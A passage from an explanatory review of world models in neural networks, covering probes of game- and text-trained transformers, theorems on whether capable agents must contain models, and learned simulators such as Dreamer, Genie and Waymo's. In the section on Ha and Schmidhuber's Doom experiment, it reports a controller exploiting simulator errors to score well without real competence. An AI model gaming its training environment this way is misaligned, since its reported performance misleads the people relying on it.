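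With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found in a transformer's activations was a pattern of such points. To check that their linear map had not imposed the pattern, they reassigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs and refitted the map. All the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also appeared gradually during training, and it held up when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

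Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Many of the process's 36 possible belief states give the same next-bit prediction, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95), but not the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). Training on the next bit had produced representations that also carried information about later bits.

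The evidence from actual poker is weaker. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 98% of the time, and a linear probe about 80%. But the rank can be computed from cards in the transcript, so the nonlinear probe may have done part of that computation rather than finding the result in the network.

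They then hid all the private cards except one player's, and trained a probe to estimate that player's chance of winning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the values from simulated games, and so accounted for about a third of the variation. The signal was strongest in the first few layers and faded afterwards, as one would expect if the probe were mostly judging the visible cards, which strongly affect the chance of winning. To show that the network had formed beliefs about the hidden cards, the probe would have to beat a baseline that uses only the visible ones.

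### Why open text may be different

Othello may be an especially favourable case. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on simpler versions of the game. In one, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, which cut the average number of flips per move from 2.2 to 0.27. In another, discs never flipped. A third combined both changes. Probes could read the board well in every version, but each simplification made it harder to change the network's predictions by editing its internal representation of the board. This held even in a version where the legal moves still depended on the whole board. A good probe score in a new setting therefore does not mean the network uses the board as Othello-GPT does.

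Brodjian and colleagues also built a world closer to video, in which two discs drift across a flat space and the network receives each moment as a row of brightness values. Linear and nonlinear probes could read the discs' positions and speeds from the activations. Yet pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the network predict the view that would follow if a disc had moved. They succeeded when they instead trained a map from the true positions to a full set of activations and used its output to overwrite the network's own. Their explanation is that the network never forms a single abstract record of where the discs are. Instead, it seems to shift its recent views along and refine them into a prediction of the next one. If so, a network may need a compact state only when the observations give it no easier way to predict, as with Othello's flips.

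Ordinary text often gives a model easier ways to predict the next word than tracking the situation described. A story may state that the keys are in the drawer, and the next word often depends more on grammar or topic than on where anything is. Every Othello move changes the board and every transcript is complete, while writers leave things out, contradict themselves and describe events that never happened. Li and colleagues hoped their tools would be useful for natural language, but they tested only Othello. Karvonen cautions that chess, with its fixed rules, lacks the ambiguity of language.

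It is also harder to know which property to probe for in text than in a board game. Even on a board of 64 squares, each black, white or empty, the first researchers chose the wrong one. They probed for black and white, while the network used "mine" and "theirs", and they concluded that the representation was not linear. Nobody has a complete list of what a network might track in a novel or a news report, and there is often no true state to check its answer against.

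## Do language models represent places, times and the situations a text describes?

Some of what text describes has a true state that researchers can check a model's representations against. Paris has coordinates, a film has a release date, and a researcher who writes a story for an experiment decides where the keys in the story are.

If an LLM has this information, it gets some from its weights and some from its context. The coordinates of Paris are lasting knowledge and have to be in the weights, like the street plan in the delivery example. The model has to work out where the keys are from the context, as with the van's position. A model could do well at one and badly at the other, so each needs its own evidence.

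### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for lasting knowledge in Llama-2, a family of LLMs with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave the model one name at a time, sometimes after a short prompt, and saved the activations at the name's last token. Some names were of places around the world, in the United States or in New York City. The others were historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines, each with a date.

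They then fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each date. An LLM has thousands of activations per token, so an ordinary linear fit can match its training examples largely by luck. To limit this, they used ridge regression, which chooses the multipliers W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second term penalizes large multipliers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

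The probe for the largest model, tested on names left out of the fitting, reached an R² of 0.91 for world places and 0.86 for American ones. The probe for the smallest model scored nearly as high, at 0.88 and 0.80.

A probe trained on coordinates might produce a map from much cruder information. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, for example, the probe could learn a typical latitude for each country and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also tested probes on whole regions left out of the fitting. Within New York City, the probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs they had not been fitted on.

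Garg tested an even cruder source of information, the spelling of the name. Some names included the location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg's floor score came from a program that counted sequences of two to four characters in each name and used no language model. The table compares this floor with the published probe scores. The last two columns show the share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that each probe recovered.

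| What the model read | Floor (spelling) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | below floor | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
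| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling explains more than half of the raw score for world and US places, but the probes recovered 63–77% of the rest. The part they recovered almost certainly came from the model's weights, since the input contained little more than each place's name. This supports the claim that Llama-2 represents where places are, at the scale of a continent.

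The result doesn't hold for New York, where the 70B model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37) and the 7B model's is below that range. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might be forming maps of the city, because the largest did best. That may be true, but larger models may also just make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text.

The re-scoring makes model size look more important for dates. On headlines, the raw score rises moderately, from 0.56 to 0.75, but the share recovered rises from 21% to 54%. The entertainment result is the most secure of the six, although its floor may be low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works on the same side of the data split, so spelling cues learned from one creator's titles were little help with another's.

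A probe score can't show whether the model uses these coordinates when someone asks which of two cities is farther north. The coordinates also don't include any rule for how things change, so they are closer to a list of positions than to a simulator.

### Keeping track of a story

The other ability, which researchers call entity tracking, is following who has what and where things are as a text goes on. Whether a model also follows what the characters believe is a separate question. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared LLMs with human readers on very short stories about tidying a room. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The stories ranged in difficulty from one object in one place to four objects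 and four containers.

Forty-eight participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one version of the task they named the object's final location, and in the other they chose between two options. For the models, the researchers ran the second version by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, one where the character picks up the object from the right place and one where she picks it up from a wrong one.

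People were right 75% of the time when naming the place and 79% when choosing it. Their accuracy at naming fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest, which had three objects. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of things to follow.

The main test of scale used Pythia, a family of models with public training data. On the two-way choice, the smallest version, with 70 million weights, scored 53.5%, barely above chance. The version with 410 million reached the human level, and the one with 12 billion scored 89.6%. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty. Earlier researchers, who used lists of numbered boxes instead of stories, found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion weights and a lot of computer code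 in their training data.

To test whether the models were guessing from word associations, such as keys often being in drawers, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words such as "pothlard", or with things nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

That rules out word association, but it leaves another shortcut possible. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object. A program that followed this rule would get all of those stories right, whether they involved one object or four, without keeping track of anything. The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because a transformer can go back to any word of the story while it answers. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that accuracy alone cannot show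 which method a model uses. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

### Is there a picture of the scene?

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) examined a small Llama model as it read sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the situation, because a program that searched for the word "above" would do just as well.

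Tehenan and colleagues also ran a better test, which examined whether the relations fit together as they do in real space. There, "above" and "below" are opposite directions, and going up and then left is the same as going diagonally. In the model's activations at a late layer, "left" and "right" came within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites. But "above" and "below" missed by 63 degrees, and "in front" and "behind" missed by 84, which makes that last pair practically unrelated. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of being opposites. The reduction keeps the dimensions along which the directions vary most and discards the rest, so it probably produced some of this improvement itself.

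They also intervened on the model by adding one of the directions to its activations just before it answered a question about where the object was. The model named the added direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". Overall, it did so in 74% of trials.

This has the same weakness as the experiment in which researchers changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding the "above" direction may only make the word "above" more likely. A more convincing test would use a question whose answer depends on the position without naming it, such as which object would get wet first if it rained. The Othello interventions passed a test like this, since changing one disc in the model's representation of the board changed which moves elsewhere it treated as legal. Tehenan and colleagues also studied only static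 scenes.

### Working out the state when the question comes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied scenes that change, using the older task with numbered boxes. The text lists what is in each of seven boxes, gives a series of instructions to put, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers looked inside three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights.

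A person with pencil and paper would probably list the contents of all seven boxes and update the list after each instruction. If an LLM did something similar, its activations at the end of the text should contain the whole list. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box in question. In CodeLlama, a 13-billion-weight model trained on code, the first set was right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. The second set was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

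So the model represented the contents of one box but not of the others. That box's earlier contents weren't easiest to read in earlier layers, as they should have been if the model had gone through the changes in order, one layer after another. The model seems to gather the relevant pieces of text all at once, only after it is clear which box matters.

The model's method for handling removed objects is crude, because in effect it removes them from every box. When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a kind of tag to the word "jar", which later makes "jar" a less likely answer. The activations at the box number also carry information about the removal, but erasing that information did not restore "jar" as an answer, while erasing the tag did.

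In the standard test this always works, because no object is ever in two places. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail elsewhere, and wrote 300 examples of each of three situations to check:

- *The text removes a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3.* CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama model in 49%.
- *There is a pill in each of two boxes, and the text removes one.* The other pill also disappeared in 56% and 27% of cases.
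- *The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box.* CodeLlama left it out in 62% of cases, but the Llama model in only 1%.

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about 60–75% of the failures in the first two situations. It helped less in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. This is unusually good evidence about how a model works, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a mistake nobody had tested for, and then partly fixed it.

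Othello-GPT's activations, by contrast, contain the whole board partway through a game. This may be because the next legal move can depend on any part of the board, so the network needs all of it at every turn. In the box task, the contents of Box 5 don't matter until someone asks about them. Tang and colleagues connect their result with a 2024 finding by Li and co-authors (not the Othello group) that current models tend to compute only the variables their goal requires. Such a reduced description is called a state abstraction. In the van example, the parcels on board matter for predicting the next delivery, but a network that only had to predict possible turns could ignore them.

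This makes it risky to conclude from a failed probe that a model can't represent a fact, because the model may not have needed to work it out yet. But a model that works out facts only when a question requires them has no up-to-date representation of the scene to check new sentences against, and its local shortcuts can fail in ways that a single updated list would not.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

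Writers who mention boxes assume that readers know what a box is. A harder test uses a world whose layout the model can learn only from the prompt. For example, a grid might have 16 squares, each labelled with an arbitrary word. A program moves at random between neighbouring squares and records the word at each step: apple, lime, pear, lime, fig. The prompt contains only this list, but words next to each other in the list must be neighbours on the grid.

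In 2025, Park and colleagues found that as the list gets longer, an LLM's activations for the words come to mirror the grid. One way to measure this is the share of all the squared distance between words that lies between neighbours:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the model learns the layout, the average activations of neighbouring words move closer together and E falls.

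Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, confirmed this in four open models and then tested whether the models could use the layout. They followed the list with about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were around 40% correct, on the smaller grid, and most were worse. Some models got more than 75% right when the prompt gave each word's coordinates outright, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

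The models had difficulty even continuing the list after a slight interruption. They reliably chose a possible next word when they could carry straight on, but struggled when the list was in the user's message and the answer had to come in their reply. The layout was just as clear in their activations in the second case. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert, meaning that a probe can read them but the model can't use them.

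They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason in writing before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models they checked applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added complete worked examples to the same task. Each had its own list of words, its own examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer. The words were fruits, and every worked example assigned them to the squares differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to another. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, with up to 32 worked examples. It rose even when the examples used grids of a different shape.

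The layout did not become clearer in the activations with more examples. To find out whether the models were using it more, Matsutani and colleagues erased it and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For comparison, they erased a random, unrelated part of the activations that was the same size. They tested 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five grids. With no worked examples, erasing the layout did more damage than the random erasure in only one combination. With 16 examples, it did more damage in nine, and the gap between the two moved in the predicted direction in all 15.

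The effect is real but modest. In seven of the 15 combinations, erasing the layout did less damage with worked examples than without, and the gap changed only because random erasure had become even less harmful. Elimination also explains much of the improvement in accuracy. On a 16-square grid, the examples of the rule and the question use up 13 of the fruits, none of which can be the answer. A model that rules them out has a one-in-three chance of guessing right without any map. To test for this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words in the final question, which destroys the information about neighbours, and the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before.

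The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that models given no worked examples form the layout but make little use of it. Lepori and colleagues saw no benefit from adding three worked examples, which kept the same words in the same squares. Matsutani and colleagues used many more examples, changed the words every time, and found that accuracy rose with the number of examples. Neither group tested the effect of changing the words alone, so it isn't clear how much that matters. For the open models, "unable to use" is probably too strong, and "brought into use" is generous.

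The evidence for real use is stronger in the newest models. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with little or no written reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 worked examples. Shuffling the list clearly worsened the performance of all three models, so they must have been using information about which words were neighbours. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect these models' activations, so nobody has yet checked whether they have the same kind of internal grid as the open models.

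## Must a system that plans well contain a model of its environment?

Some researchers have tried to prove from behavior alone that any system that acts well enough must contain a model of its surroundings, however it works inside. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite, that a machine needs no internal copy of the world because it can keep looking at it and reacting.

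### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator, which is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady. A thermostat is an example. The system is in some state S (the weather), the regulator responds with an action R (a heating setting), and together they fix an outcome Z (the room's temperature). A regulator succeeds, by their definition, if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes vary:

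H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of weather. In two of them, the thermostat always brings the room to 20°C. In the third, it picks at random, with equal probability, between a setting that gives 20°C and one that gives 15°C. Overall, the room is at 20°C with probability 5/6 and at 15°C with probability 1/6, an entropy of 0.65 bits. (The probabilities follow an example in a blog post, *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.) If the thermostat always picks the 20°C setting in the third kind of weather, the entropy falls to zero.

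Conant and Ashby proved that a similar improvement is possible whenever a regulator's random choices lead to different outcomes. If two settings give the same outcome, choosing between them at random does no harm but is needlessly complicated. The theorem therefore establishes only that the simplest of the best regulators does one fixed thing in each state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

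Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title. The function h may be constant, so a heater stuck on one setting counts as a model of the weather if that setting suits every kind of weather. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally good regulators are not models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a living room to 350°F (177°C) would get a perfect score. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

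Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the slogan by changing what "model" means. They proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to sensor input. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers simple robots that seem to manage without a model only because it counts such trivial beliefs as a model.

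### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more informative theorem by using a more demanding test of competence. They asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They focused on causal models, which describe both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone altered one part of the environment.

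One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received the same treatment. If the treatment lowers fever without curing infection, a normal temperature is no longer a good sign that a patient is at low risk. The doctor can't learn this by trial and error on the new patients, and must already know how treatment, infection and fever affect one another. Old records showing that fever and infection occur together would not be enough, because the doctor couldn't tell from them which one causes the other.

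Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally after every change of a certain broad kind to its environment, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its success. Their method mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent's decision flips, which reveals something about the underlying probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

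The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. It also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as judging a patient's risk, whereas a planning agent's actions change the situation it faces next.

### Reading a probability from a bet

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assumed that the agent always knows the current state and does not randomize its actions. They defined a world model as the rule that gives the probability P that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

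Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assumed that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with a δ of 0 is optimal, and one with a δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent would.

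The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an automated delivery van can try to cross a canal by a swing bridge, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. An engineer gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: flash its left indicator and then cross *at most* k times in ten attempts, or flash its right indicator and then cross *more than* k times. The van can't influence how often its attempts succeed, so its only choice is which bet to take, and the indicator shows which one it chose.

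| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

As the engineer raises k, an optimal van switches bets at 7, so the engineer estimates the probability as 7/10. The van never has to output a probability, but to choose well it must act as if it had one. The estimate is approximate, because an optimal van would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

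A less competent van gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5, it may take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the engineer's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Richens and colleagues' general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate. Each attempt takes two subgoals and the indicator takes one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For this van the bound is about 0.20, twice the largest error that could actually occur. For 100 attempts it falls to about 0.06. Even an agent that often fails must therefore act on accurate probabilities if it maintains the same relative success rate on very long goals.

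The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the van got across the bridge on only 1% of attempts, the permitted error after 100 attempts, again with δ = 0.5, would be 0.014, which is larger than the probability of 0.01 itself. The van could treat the crossing as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a model of its environment. To get a van across a river on its next move, the agent needs to know only that the bridge is a better choice than the ferry, not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for such immediate goals places no useful limits on these probabilities.

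### Where is the model?

The theorem concerns the agent's *policy*, the complete list of what it would do for every goal and every history. It applies whatever mechanism produces that behaviour, even a lookup table like Blockhead with the right action stored for every case. The engineer could extract the same probabilities from the table. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

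They also argue that any capable enough network must contain the model in its activations, since the activations produce the behaviour. This is true of the activations across all possible goals taken together, but each bet reveals only one choice. The network may compute only what that choice requires, just as the language models in the box task worked out the contents of one box when asked about it. A probe on the activations for one goal might therefore find no general model.

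Real agents also break the assumptions. Many do very well on some goals and very badly on others, and the bound is useless if an agent always fails at even one goal. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents always failed at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but even a small town has far more than 20 states.

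In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring one failure rate for all goals. They proved that a suboptimal agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state can't maintain any fixed failure rate as goals become deeper. The 2025 theorem still holds at any given depth, but their result undermines the idea that one can recover an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent by using ever deeper goals. The proof doesn't cover agents with memory.

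Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time. An agent that shops online, for example, needs an accurate idea of what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but may be wrong about pages it never uses. If it does well on goals that isolate one such step, its behaviour determines a good estimate of that step's probability. Part of the permitted error shrinks as 1/n, but another part depends on the failure rate and doesn't shrink with depth. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent understands a step but can't discover an unknown probability.

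In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below 0.5. Some limit of this kind is necessary because an agent that knew nothing could win half the time by tossing a coin to choose between the two bets. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomize.

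The paper also covers agents that can't see the whole state, as does Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Their method restarts the environment repeatedly to test the agent from the same situation. It recovers a model of what the agent will observe next. Predicting observations is closer to what a network does when it reads logs or text without direct access to the state behind them.

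### Lookahead inside trained networks

Researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether a network considers future steps. Designers give some agents a separate learned simulator to plan with, but the networks in the following studies had none.

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network can choose a move in a single pass, without trying out sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the network puzzles in which the best first move depends on a later one. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square. The researchers altered each position slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. The network's choice of first move worsened unusually sharply when the copied activations were for the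 square where the player's second move would land.

The later move's square might matter for some other reason, such as a piece standing there under attack, but two other findings together make lookahead the better explanation, at least for puzzles with one clearly best line. The researchers found a component that carried information from the later move's square to the first move's square, and a probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy. These findings don't show that the network compares many possible lines, as a conventional chess program does.

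The evidence from Sokoban is closer to planning in the ordinary sense. In this puzzle game, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from rewards alone. Using linear probes on its activations, they could predict which way it would later move across each square and push each box. These plans developed over several internal steps, with routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from their destinations. The researchers could steer the agent onto a different route by adding to its activations the probes' vectors for that route. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving.

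Rhyme is again the clearest example in language models. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had the word "rabbit" active before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". Simply making "green" more likely would not explain why the earlier words changed to fit it. The later experiment that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" is similar evidence.

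A planned rhyme is a model of the network's own next line rather than of an outside environment. The Sokoban agent's plans are closer to what the theorems describe, because they include where its actions will move the boxes. But the probes detected the particular plan the agent had formed, and a general rule for what any push would do is harder to find with probes.

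## How do systems trained to simulate an environment work, and how faithful are they?

Designers give some AI systems a separate part that learns to predict what any action would do. In robotics and video generation, "world model" usually means a learned simulator of this kind. Researchers know such a system has a simulator without searching its activations, so the question is how accurate its predictions are and for how many steps they stay accurate.

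### The parts of a learned simulator

Suppose the delivery company fits the van with a camera and records each image together with the driver's steering and braking. In Zhu's notation, the street at time t is in a state sₜ and the driver takes an action aₜ, but the camera captures only an observation oₜ, which leaves out parts of the state such as a bus around the corner.

A learned simulator first needs an *encoder*, φ, which turns the images so far into a compact set of numbers called the latent state:

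zₜ = φ(o₁, …, oₜ)

A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and most of them describe details, such as the texture of the road, that hardly affect where the van can go.

A *transition model*, g, then predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. In the simplest version, training compares ẑₜ₊₁ with the encoding of the image that actually came next and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. For a rollout, the system feeds each prediction back in to produce the next one, so ẑₜ₊₂ = g(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁).

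Engineers can use rollouts to train a policy, a network that picks actions, by letting it practise in the simulator instead of on the street. They can also skip the policy and search for a plan. If z₀ is the present latent state and z* is the encoding of a picture of the goal, the planner looks for the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimize

‖ẑₙ − z*‖

that is, the distance between where the rollout ends and the goal. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, do this for robot arms. Their planner tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot carries out the beginning of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

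### An agent that exploited its simulator

According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber established this design in 2018. One network compressed the frames of a video game, a second predicted the next compressed frame, and a very simple controller chose the actions.

In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, the controller learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom by practising only in the simulator. It found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the simulator but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a controller that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator's predictions more random to make its flaws harder to exploit. The controller's survival time fell to about 920 steps in the simulator but rose to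 about 1,090 in the real game.

Training an agent in a simulator selects for behavior that scores well there, and behavior that exploits the simulator's errors can score very well. A simulator that is accurate on average may therefore still be wrong in the situations the agent seeks out.

The Dreamer series of agents extended the same approach. Its latent state has a fixed part, which carries information forward, and a random part for things the system can't predict. If a bus may or may not pull out, a model with only the fixed part tends to predict something in between, whereas Dreamer can sample either outcome. Wang and colleagues report that the second version reached human level on Atari games, and that the third trained stably in more than 150 environments without anyone adjusting its settings. Other researchers have used Dreamer to train a physical robot.

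### How errors build up

If a simulator predicts each step with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step rollouts (0.99¹⁰⁰) will contain no mistakes. Video requires even higher accuracy per step, because one minute at 24 frames a second is 1,440 frames. To have an even chance of generating that minute without a ruinous error, the simulator must keep the chance of one below about 1 in 2,000 per frame.

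Real errors aren't independent, because after the first mistake the transition model has to predict from its own flawed output. That output may look unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. But in some environments, small errors don't change the outcome. A simulator that is slightly wrong about how a marble enters a bowl will still correctly predict that it ends up at the bottom. An agent can also avoid long rollouts by observing the world again after every few actions, as the robot arms do. A video generator that creates an imaginary world can't correct its errors this way, because it has only its own earlier frames to refer to.

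### Generating the next frame

Video generators of this kind produce each new picture from the previous pictures and the user's action. Early ones lost track of a scene almost at once. Willison (2024) describes Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft, in which a player who looked up at the sky and down again found a completely new landscape.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a world from a written description, was a large improvement over earlier systems. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. For example, trees beside a building were the same after going out of view and coming back. Genie 3 does this without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also listed weaknesses, including simulating the geography of real places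 and interactions between several independent characters.

Later reports give more modest figures for Genie 3. Google's *Project Genie*, the public version released in January 2026, limits each session to 60 seconds. TechSpot reports from a Google talk that the first release could keep a world consistent for only a few seconds, and the improved one for about a minute. These figures may refer to different things, since a scene can look right from moment to moment even when the model no longer retains what is behind the viewer.

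The newest version, Genie 4, appeared on October 27, 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. It also generates sound and characters who hold conversations. Gemini, Google's LLM, helps keep the scene coherent by monitoring it between the user's inputs and steering it, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). Details still drift, and objects sometimes change abruptly or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*.

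Many traffic incidents fit within a two-minute simulation. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator for its driverless cars on top of Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching lidar data, the laser measurements that the cars use to judge distance. One simulation begins with a recording of a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the simulated car swerves to avoid it. The simulator can also produce events that the cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A simulator is most useful for these rare events, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for them because there are few recordings to compare it with.

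### Predicting without pictures

A system that has to generate every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for the task, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent state of the next image without generating the image. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent numbers and those computed from the actual image.

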